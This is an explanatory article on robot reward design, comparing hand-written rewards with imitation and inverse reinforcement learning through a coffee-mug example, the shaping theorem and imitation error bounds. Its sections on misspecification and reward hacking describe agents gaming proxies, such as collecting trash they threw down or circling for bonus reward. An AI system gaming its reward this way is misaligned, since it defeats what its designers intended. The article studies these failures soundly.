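# Robot objectives written by hand or learned from demonstrations: the trade-offs in reward design

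## How a robot is given an objective

A robot's objective is the criterion that a planner or learning algorithm uses to rank possible behaviors. Engineers can write this criterion as a formula, a practice rooted in control engineering and reinforcement learning. Alternatively, people can perform the task while the robot records them, and a learning algorithm can then copy their actions or estimate their goal. This approach is called imitation learning, learning from demonstration or programming by demonstration, among other names. Many robots use both approaches.

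A home robot might have to carry a full mug of coffee from the kitchen counter to the table. The *state* at any moment includes the positions of the mug, the furniture, the people and the robot's own wheels and joints, as well as the movement of the coffee. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as setting a wheel speed and a torque at each joint. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action from what it observes. The robot observes less than the full state. For example, *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), points out that a camera image can give an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain.

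Suppose the household counts a trip as a success if the mug reaches the table within a minute, at least 95% full, without the robot bumping anyone on the way. This is the *task metric*, the measure of success the designer cares about, though the robot may never train on it.

### A written reward

A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each state or action. The *return* is the sum of those numbers over a run, and the robot plans or trains to make it as large as possible. For the mug, an engineer might write a reward with terms for distance, spilling and time, which add up over a trip to:

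return = 50 for arriving − 1 per metre − 1 per second − w per millilitre spilled

The engineer has to choose the weight w. Suppose the robot can take a short route over a raised door sill that jolts the arm, or a long route through the hall.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4 m | 7 m |
| Time | 8 s | 14 s |
| Average spill | 10 ml | 1 ml |
| Return if w = 0.5 | 33 | 28.5 |
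| Return if w = 2 | 18 | 27 |

With w at 0.5 the best policy goes over the sill, and with w at 2 it goes round. The two routes tie at w = 1, where the nine extra millilitres spilled on the short route carry the same penalty as the three extra metres and six extra seconds on the long one. A weight sets an exchange rate, and few people have one in mind for spilled coffee and seconds of waiting. Abbeel and Ng (2004) described the same problem for highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and anyone writing a driving reward must give each an exact weight.

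One easily missed choice in the formula is that the robot maximises the *expected* return, the average over many runs, because spills vary from trip to trip. A short route that loses 10 ml every time has the same expected return as an equally short one that loses nothing on nine trips out of ten and 100 ml on the other, though a household may not regard them as equal.

The return also depends on the *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The table uses γ = 1, which means no discounting. If γ is 0.9 per second and the spill happens halfway along, the short route again has the higher return, about −0.1 against −1.1, even though the weight on spilling, w, is still 2. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, observe that the undiscounted sum is generally the right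 specification for tasks with a clear end, like a drive, but that nearly all the papers they reviewed discount anyway because it helps the learning algorithm.

Two kinds of software can use such a formula. A planner with a map searches for the path that minimizes a *cost function*, which is the reward with the sign reversed. At w = 2, the short route has a cost of 32 and the long route 23, so the planner picks the long one. These figures leave out the 50 points for arriving, which both routes earn. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the robot learns by trial and error. It repeatedly runs its current policy, collects the rewards, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns.

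The timing of rewards matters a good deal in RL. A *sparse* reward is given only for finishing the task, for example 1 when the mug stands on the table and 0 otherwise. An arm that starts with random movements may go a very long time without receiving any reward, and so without learning anything. A *dense* reward is also given for intermediate steps, such as each metre of progress towards the table. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*, and it can change which policy is best.

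All this assumes that the robot can measure the quantities in the formula. Gao and colleagues distinguish the distance between objects, which software can compute from their positions, from cleanliness, which needs other evidence. Spilling is also hard to measure directly. Home robots have no sensor for how much liquid is lost, so engineers use a proxy. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the sample code for a "coffee orientation" term checks whether the gripper points the right way. This is a reasonable proxy, but coffee can still spill if the robot brakes hard while the gripper is level.

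*Misspecification* is any difference between the objective the robot receives and what its designers want. It can come from a bad weight, a bad stand-in, or a missing term. The formula above has no term for people, so a route that clips someone's elbow scores as well as one that doesn't. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for when a policy scores highly on the given reward but fails to do what the designers intended. The Stanford course chapter *Imitation Learning* describes a robot that earns a reward for each piece of trash it collects, and that may learn to throw the trash back on the ground and pick it up again. Similarly, if the mug robot's reward relies on a camera to detect spills on the floor, the robot could pour half the coffee down the sink before setting off so that there is less to spill.

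### Twenty demonstrations

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person performing the task. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to make one. In the first, a person guides the robot's arm by hand. This takes little training and records the movement in the robot's own joint angles, but it suits arms better than legged robots or many-fingered hands. In the second, the person steers the robot with a joystick or a virtual-reality headset. This works on more complicated machines, but someone has to build the interface and the person has to learn to use it. In the third, the person performs the task without the robot while cameras record it. This is the easiest method for the person but the hardest to build software for, because the software must translate human movements into ones the robot can make.

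Suppose the household guides the robot through twenty 14-second trips, all by the long route. At ten samples a second, the recordings contain 2,800 pairs of observation and action. *Behaviour cloning* uses them to train the policy to predict the demonstrated action in each situation, that is, to give it high probability. Training minimises the average of −log π(a | h), where π is the policy, a is the demonstrated action and h is what the robot had observed up to then.

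This procedure uses no reward. If the people slowed down at the corner, the robot does too, without anyone having to choose a number for spilled coffee. Gao and colleagues give the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup, which people can show but would struggle to specify.

A cloned policy has no measure of whether one route is better than another, so its behaviour in a rearranged kitchen depends on how well the old recordings carry over. A policy that closely matches the recorded actions can still fail to deliver the mug, because a small error can take the robot into situations that no demonstration covered. Averaging good demonstrations can also produce a bad action. If ten people pass a chair on the left and ten on the right, a policy that learns the average action drives into the chair. Newer methods generate whole sequences of actions from random noise, so different samples can follow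 different routes.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses the same twenty recordings differently. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The reward is usually a weighted sum of *features*, quantities such as distance, time and volume that software can compute from the state. The algorithm looks for weights that give the demonstrated behaviour at least as high a return as the alternatives. The robot then plans or trains with the inferred reward.

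In the mug example, if the weights on metres and seconds are fixed at 1, the long route is at least as good as the short one when 21 + w ≤ 12 + 10w, which simplifies to w ≥ 1. The twenty demonstrations therefore rule out w = 0.5, but they don't distinguish between 2, 5 and 500.

The difference has no effect while the house and furniture stay the same. But if someone leaves a pram in the hall and the long route grows to 12 metres and 24 seconds, the short route has a lower total penalty than the long one at w = 2 (32 against 38) and a higher one at w = 5 (62 against 41). Both rewards fit every demonstration perfectly, yet the robot would take a different route under each. IRL methods therefore need some extra principle for choosing among the rewards that fit.

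In exchange, the robot gets an objective it can use in new situations. The Stanford chapter compares two learners that watch an expert drive across a city. The cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. The other learner learns that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and no stop signs, and it can look for such roads anywhere.

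### Between written and learned

Written and learned rewards are better understood as the ends of a range. In the example above, somebody had to choose metres, seconds and millilitres as the features to weigh. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study nearly the same task, with a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Their reward has weights on the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person and how upright the cup is. Such features can come from an engineer, a separate learning step or a language model that reads a description of the task, but IRL of this kind starts from some list. The algorithm can't learn a weight for a feature missing from that list, such as the distance to people, however many careful demonstrations it is given, and it may give weight to an irrelevant feature, such as the distance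 to an apple on the counter, because of coincidences in the recordings.

Behaviour cloning doesn't require a list of features, but engineers still have to make design choices. Ravichandar and colleagues note that engineers often specify by hand what the robot treats as its state. They say this kind of design work is why many methods need only a few demonstrations (fewer than ten for some simple movements). Without it, the methods need considerably more data.

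People also select the recordings, and this often brings back a written objective. Gao and colleagues describe MimicGen, a system that turned roughly 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 by adapting them to new object positions, running each adapted version and keeping those that succeeded. This selection requires a test of success, which is a sparse reward. Another method in the survey, CUPID, estimates how much each demonstration raises or lowers the expected return and discards the harmful ones, so it also needs a defined return.

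Engineers who write rewards by hand usually also learn a good deal from the robot's behaviour. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind published driving rewards how they had designed them. All eight teams that described their process had followed some version of the same procedure. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or the terms, repeating this until the driving looked satisfactory. An engineer who raises w from 0.5 to 2 after a spill on the kitchen floor is doing much the same.

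*Hybrid methods* deliberately combine a written objective or human tuning with learning from demonstrations, from people's preferences between two behaviours, or from trial and error. The reward can also come from a trained model. In *PAKT* (2026), a system for assembly tasks such as inserting pegs and memory modules, a classifier scores the camera images, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Each of the four tasks has its own classifier because success looks different in each. A more general *learned reward model* scores robot behaviour, usually from a video and an instruction.

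### What is different about a physical robot

Much of this would also apply to a program that plays a video game, but a physical robot adds difficulties. The most obvious is time. If a trip with the mug takes 14 seconds, and refilling the mug and returning the robot takes another minute, a thousand trials take more than twenty hours, assuming nothing breaks. Gao and colleagues note that trials also require equipment, energy and human supervision. A failed attempt may also leave the robot somewhere it cannot continue from.

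Simulation is the usual way around this problem, since thousands of simulated robots can practise at once and the software has the exact position of everything in the scene. But it shifts part of the problem to making the simulation match reality. In one household simulator that Gao and colleagues discuss, dirt particles vanish when the cleaning tool touches them, so a policy can succeed at cleaning without scrubbing. In a cabinet task from the same survey, training in an exact digital copy of the scene gave 100% success in simulation but 25% in the real world.

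Mistakes can also hurt people or damage things, sometimes even when the controller works as designed. A second survey titled *Physical AI* (2026) describes a controller that holds a position accurately but damages a fragile object because nothing monitors the contact force. Engineers therefore often impose some requirements as fixed limits instead of including them in the reward. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a system in which coding agents improve policies on real robots, a trial ends immediately and counts as a failure if the robot leaves the permitted range of positions and movements.

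Success is also hard to detect from sensors. To detect that a pin is in its hole, ENPIRE's reward function combines visual alignment, gripper height and estimated force. For threading a zip tie, it uses two camera views because a single view could falsely show success. Such errors make the final score less accurate, and if the check is also the reward, a policy that only looks successful on camera gets the same reward as one that does the task.

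### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on written and learned objectives includes theorems and field trials. Theorems establish what follows from stated assumptions, such as which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, or how errors grow when a cloned policy leaves the demonstrated situations. They do not show how often a real setting, such as a kitchen, meets those assumptions. Field trials test hand-tuned and learned cost functions on real vehicles and terrain, and can measure engineering hours as well as failures. However, few such trials exist, and the results of each depend on the particular machine and the skill of the team that did the tuning.

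Surveys, audits and user studies show what people do when they write a reward or guide a robot arm, including the mistakes they don't notice. A mistake that is common in these studies is a reason to worry about a method, but it doesn't measure how much worse the robot performs. Controlled experiments can measure that. Most are run in simulation or on a single arm at a bench, where researchers can change the reward, the demonstrations or the training procedure and hold the rest fixed. Their results are only as good as the task metric, and a high success rate at inserting pegs may be weak evidence of how a robot will behave when it carries hot coffee past a child.

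## What theory shows about rewards written by hand

A sparse reward is easy to get right, but a robot may hardly ever receive it. Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with four possible actions each time. A robot that acts at random succeeds about once in 4¹⁰ (roughly a million) attempts, which would take more than five months at 14 seconds each. Every failed attempt returns 0, so the learning algorithm has no basis for favouring one action over another. Even after a success, it has only one number from which to judge all ten choices.

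*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient RL. Designers therefore reward the robot for intermediate progress. The best-known theorem about written rewards concerns how these extra rewards affect the best policy.

### Intermediate rewards and the shaping theorem

Suppose a robot starts 5 steps from its goal. The goal pays 10, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and an engineer adds 1 for each step closer, with no charge for stepping back. If the robot walks straight to the goal, it collects five 1s, plus the 10 on its last step:

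(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) + 10γ⁴ ≈ 4.9 + 9.6 = 14.5

If it steps forward, steps back and repeats this for ever, it collects 1 on every other step:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 50

So the policy with the highest return never reaches the goal. Raising the reward for the goal would help only if it exceeded about 49, or about 499 with γ at 0.999. A time limit of 20 steps prevents the endless loop but still rewards delay, since a robot that rocks back and forth seven times and arrives on step 19 has a return of about 19.2. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs or delayed finishing.

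Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use this reward as an example of misspecification. Its return is the number of steps taken towards the goal, so an agent maximizes it by taking as many of those steps as possible. The designer wanted to reduce travel time. A reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal matches that aim, because its return is minus the travel time.

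*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the problem when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of added reward never causes this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

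F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any policy that is optimal with F added is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

To see why, add up the extra rewards over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run ends in a terminal state where Φ is 0, or goes on forever with Φ bounded, the γⁿΦ(sₙ) term disappears. Every run from s₀ then gains exactly −Φ(s₀), whatever the robot does. Adding the same number to every policy's return doesn't change which return is highest or the gaps between policies, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

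In the example, let Φ be minus the distance, so that it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. A step forward from the start now earns about 1.04 and the step back costs 0.95. Both policies gain 5 over a whole run:

| Return | Goal reward only | With 1 per step closer | With the potential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Rock back and forth for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 5 |

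Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer has further knowledge about that environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting. The extra rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero, or the robot can collect extra reward by going round it. A potential works like height above sea level, since walkers who return to their starting point have climbed exactly as far as they have descended, whatever route they take.

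A designer can easily break the theorem's conditions. The potential must depend only on the state and must stay fixed during training. In tasks that end, it must be zero in every terminal state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Without discounting, every policy must eventually end the run. Later work has relaxed some of these conditions, with mixed success. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending the guarantee to potentials that change over time, but also describes a scheme for converting other bonuses into potential form that turned out to alter the optimal policy. Many designers don't try to meet the conditions. Knox found that none of eight published driving rewards that included shaping used a recognised safe method.

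Even when every condition holds, the theorem covers only which policy is best, not how quickly the robot finds it, and speed was the reason for adding intermediate rewards. Klassen explains that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the highest expected return available from each state. With that potential, the robot can choose well by looking one step ahead. But a designer who had that function would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess.

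Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the guess matters. Their simulated agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid with a line of lava that had a single gap, and it could see only a small patch of the grid. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance made no detectable difference compared with the sparse reward, although the theorem covers both potentials. They also tried a bonus for getting closer with no penalty for moving away, as in the example above, and none of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task.

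The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava early in training, because Φ must be zero in terminal states, which include the lava. Halfway along the path, stepping into the lava earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The bonuses even out over a whole run, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has barely begun to learn can't yet account for the later bonuses. These deaths waste some computing time in a grid world, but the equivalent for a physical robot is a series of falls or collisions before it learns to avoid them.

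### Leaving something out

The shaping theorem takes the original reward as given. If the mug robot's reward has no term for people, adding a potential leaves that omission unchanged. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a robot keeps optimising such a reward.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot's reward covers only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it within these limits.

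If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its reward, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system, where utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares can total at most 100. The same formula can describe a home robot that a household judges on tidiness, speed, quiet and undamaged furniture. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, the robot starts at 1 for tidiness and speed and 7 for quiet and undamaged furniture, and its reward covers only tidiness and speed.

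| | Tidiness | Speed | Quiet | Furniture | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Possible midpoint | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the midpoint, the household is in its best possible state. Anyone who checked on the robot then would have concluded that the reward was working well.

The main theorem is stronger. Optimising the incomplete reward eventually drives utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, the second condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This condition typically holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns or becomes steadily harder to increase.

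How far this applies to a real robot depends largely on whether the omitted attribute competes with the rewarded ones. A robot rewarded for speed may well scratch the furniture. But a penalty on energy use might also make the arm quieter, in which case leaving noise out of the reward does little harm. The theorem also describes the result of optimisation in the limit, whereas real motors have a maximum torque and training runs stop. If the robot in the table had stopped at the midpoint, the household would have gained from its incomplete reward.

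The basic model also assumes that someone writes the reward once and never revises it, but in practice engineers watch the robot and adjust the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed revision too, assuming that the robot lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one. If the person keeps switching the reward to whichever attributes matter most, utility keeps rising until the leading attributes matter equally. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the reward. If the robot might also lower omitted attributes for no gain, the only strategy with a guaranteed outcome is to switch it off at once.

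Keeping the omitted attributes fixed would also prevent the decline, but it is hard to get a robot to leave alone many things that nobody has written down.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, did without the assumptions about resources and asked a weaker question: could a policy that scores better on the given reward be worse in reality? They call the given reward the *proxy* and compare it with a *true reward* that captures what the designers want. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The pair of rewards is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

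J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward for each | A pair in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone scores above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
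| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom score above kitchen alone |

It is hard to tell by eye which of these simplifications are safe, and the safe ones stop being safe if the robot can choose at random. In the first row, for example, cleaning only the attic on half of all days has a higher proxy return than cleaning only the kitchen every day (0.5 versus 0) but a lower true value (0.5 versus 1).

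Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the robot can use every stochastic policy, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies as equal.

The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and action, with the rewards as weights and later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A robot that can adjust its action probabilities continuously can make that change. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't rule this out, because those policies still allow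 small adjustments.

With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also applies the same definition to errors in a simulator. Even when the reward is correct, two models of how the world responds to actions can rank two policies in opposite orders, and with a large enough set of policies this is essentially unavoidable. In the household simulator where dirt vanishes on contact, for example, brushing the floor lightly could score above scrubbing it because it is faster.

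The weakness of these results for real robots is that a proxy reward counts as hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies. The definition treats a misranking that loses a millilitre of coffee the same as one that injures someone, and training may never come near either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. But failures can be sudden. In some experiments, the proxy and true returns rose together at first, then the true return collapsed as the proxy return kept climbing.

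*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what engineers worry about. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. Misranking a few policies doesn't count as reward hacking if the final policy is still an improvement on the reference.

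*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also offers some theory about stopping early, for methods with a single setting that controls how strongly they optimise the proxy. Under fairly general conditions, as the setting increases, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is one best place to stop. The result concerns choosing among a language model's outputs, whereas training a robot policy usually involves many settings at once. Finding the turning point also requires some measure of the true reward.

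### Tasks that no reward captures

All this assumes that a true reward exists. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no true reward that is *Markov*, meaning one that depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

A hospital robot might drive down two corridors on every trip. The staff don't mind whether it keeps left or right, as long as it does the same in both, because then they can predict where it will be. The acceptable policies are left–left and right–right. For both to be optimal, left and right must be equally good in each corridor, but then left–right and right–left are optimal too. No choice of rewards can therefore make only the acceptable policies optimal. Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the task is to pick any direction and always move in it.

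"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of individual runs. Each definition includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that, for a known finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. This could affect a manufacturer that wants to ship one reward function to many different homes.

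The usual remedy is to add information to the state. If the hospital robot's state includes which side it used last, a penalty for switching sides solves the problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues resolved one of their own counterexamples in follow-up work by constructing a richer state. But the designer has to anticipate which parts of the past will matter, and a state that records everything soon becomes too large to learn from.

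*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three further classes of task that cause trouble: those with several objectives, those that depend on risk, and those that depend on what the robot could have done. Risk matters, for example, to a household that minds one large coffee spill more than ten small ones with the same total. To reflect this, the reward must penalise the total spilled on a trip more than proportionally, so the state must include a running total of what has spilled.

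It is unclear how often these limits affect working robots. Abel and colleagues count a reward as expressing a task only if it makes every acceptable policy exactly optimal and all others worse. When they allowed acceptable policies to be near-optimal, more tasks became expressible. They also drew sets of acceptable policies at random, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and found some tasks that no reward could express in nearly every setting they tried. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, people don't choose household tasks at random, and "bring the coffee without spilling it" is probably much easier to express than most of the tasks in that sample.

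## What theory shows about learning from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning uses no reward, so it can't suffer from a missing term or a badly chosen weight. Its typical problem is that the finished policy's own actions lead it into situations that can differ from the ones people chose for the recordings.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a cloned policy steers the mug robot slightly closer to the door frame than any person did. No recording starts from there, so the next action is more likely to be wrong, and a second wrong action takes the robot somewhere even less familiar. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a run, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, in the situations the demonstrator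 visits. If J is the expected total cost of a run, π the cloned policy and π* the demonstrator's, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 (ten seconds at ten decisions a second), the bound allows an extra cost of 10 out of a possible 100. A program that made 100 independent predictions at the same error rate would get 0.1 wrong on average.

The difference comes from mistakes the robot never recovers from. Since ε is an average over the run, all the errors could fall on the first decision, which would then be wrong 10% of the time. If a wrong first decision ruins the whole run, the expected extra cost is 10% of 100, or 10. If the errors are spread evenly and the first error still ruins everything after it, the expected extra cost is about 4.9. No general bound can be tighter than T²ε, but a robot that tends to return to familiar places will do much better than the bound.

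Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", that trains the policy on its own mistakes:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot run the policy, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would have taken in each one.
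4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

If the resulting policy has an error rate of ε in the situations that it visits itself, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the demonstrator can correct the mistake, for example by steering a robot away from the sofa. With the same ε and T, the extra cost is at most 0.1 if u is 1, and at most 0.5 if u is 5. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, such as dropping a mug of coffee, u is 100 and the bound is back at 10.

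This comparison slightly favors DAgger because the two bounds use different error rates, and it is harder to predict what a person would do in every bad situation the robot gets into than on an ordinary trip. DAgger's guarantee also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep neural networks don't generally have, and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. In its simplest form, it assumes unlimited data in each round. The demonstrator also has to say which command they would have given at each tenth of a second while the robot was driving.

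### Longer runs and continuous actions

The T² bound, which suggests that cloning is a poor choice for long tasks, is often too pessimistic when training minimises the average of −log π(a | h), the usual loss for cloning. Foster, Block and Misra showed this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024).

A simplified version of the argument considers whole runs instead of single decisions. Suppose a candidate policy would differ from the demonstrator at some point in 10% of runs. The chance that it matches 100 demonstrations from start to finish is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, regardless of how long the runs last. Training on 100 complete runs therefore eliminates nearly all such candidates. A policy that differs in fewer than 10% of runs has an extra cost below 10% of T, even if every difference ruins the run. This bound grows with T instead of T², and if only final success counts, it doesn't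 depend on the length of the run.

This requires a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, a set of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own, and policies that use the same rule at every time step. If the rule can differ between time steps, the number of candidates multiplies at every step and the T² dependence returns, as it generally does when demonstrators vary their actions. When these conditions hold, Foster and colleagues proved that asking the demonstrator for labels during training, as DAgger does, brings no improvement without further assumptions about the policies. In their experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the cloned policy worse relative to the expert.

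People in a kitchen probably don't meet these conditions. They vary what they do, and they react to things the robot may not observe, such as footsteps in the next room.

The argument relies on counting exact matches, which raises another difficulty for robot arms. A joint torque is a real number, so a learned policy will almost never reproduce it exactly and will differ from the demonstrator in every run. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if each step enlarged an error by 10%, a deviation of 0.01 mm would reach about 14 cm after 100 steps.

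This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out if nobody intervenes. The proof involves two possible robots, each with its own demonstrator, and recordings that don't reveal which robot is the real one. Each demonstrator's corrections keep their own robot stable but would make the other unstable. Sending no commands would be safe for both robots, but it wouldn't imitate either demonstrator. A policy that imitates the recordings well therefore risks making the wrong corrections. The result covers smooth, deterministic policies from any method that learns only from recordings, including IRL without further trials. It doesn't apply if the learner already knows how the robot responds to commands.

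Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around the problem. One is *action chunking*, where the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before taking a new observation. Another is to draw actions from a diffusion model, which generates them from random noise. Engineers had adopted both methods mainly for other reasons, such as coping with demonstrators who pass a chair on different sides. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. The diffusion policy did better, and adding chunks of four or eight actions helped further, but every learned policy eventually did worse than sending no commands at all.

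Plain cloning can also work if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, which is a reason to start some of the mug trips from awkward positions. But if the system is unstable, recordings of the expert alone are not enough in the worst case, whatever policy or algorithm is used.

These are worst-case results. The walker that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, yet its performance didn't get worse with longer runs. That is some reason to think the difficult systems are unusual, although one simulated walker is not much evidence about real robots.

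### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also predict the demonstrator's actions accurately for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. One policy trains on images that include the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both predict the recorded actions well, but on the road the first brakes only if the light is already on, while the second brakes for pedestrians.

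In such cases, a policy can have a very low error rate on recordings. Suppose a driver brakes once every 100 seconds, and the policy chooses an action ten times a second. If the policy always repeats the previous action, it matches the driver on 998 of the 1,000 decisions and is wrong only when the braking starts and stops. But when it drives the car itself, it never brakes if it starts with the brake off.

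More information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared policies with and without a record of the car's recent positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
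| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy with history predicted held-out driving more accurately but drove worse. Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because the brake light predicts braking just as well in them. Learned reward models can also predict accurately without producing good behaviour.

de Haan and colleagues proposed training one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset works. The robot can ask the demonstrator about situations where the subsets lead to different actions, which took far fewer questions than DAgger in their experiments. Alternatively, it can try out the different versions and compare their returns. This second method suits tasks such as driving, where nobody wants to put a person into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets into. But it requires a reward, which cloning was meant to avoid.

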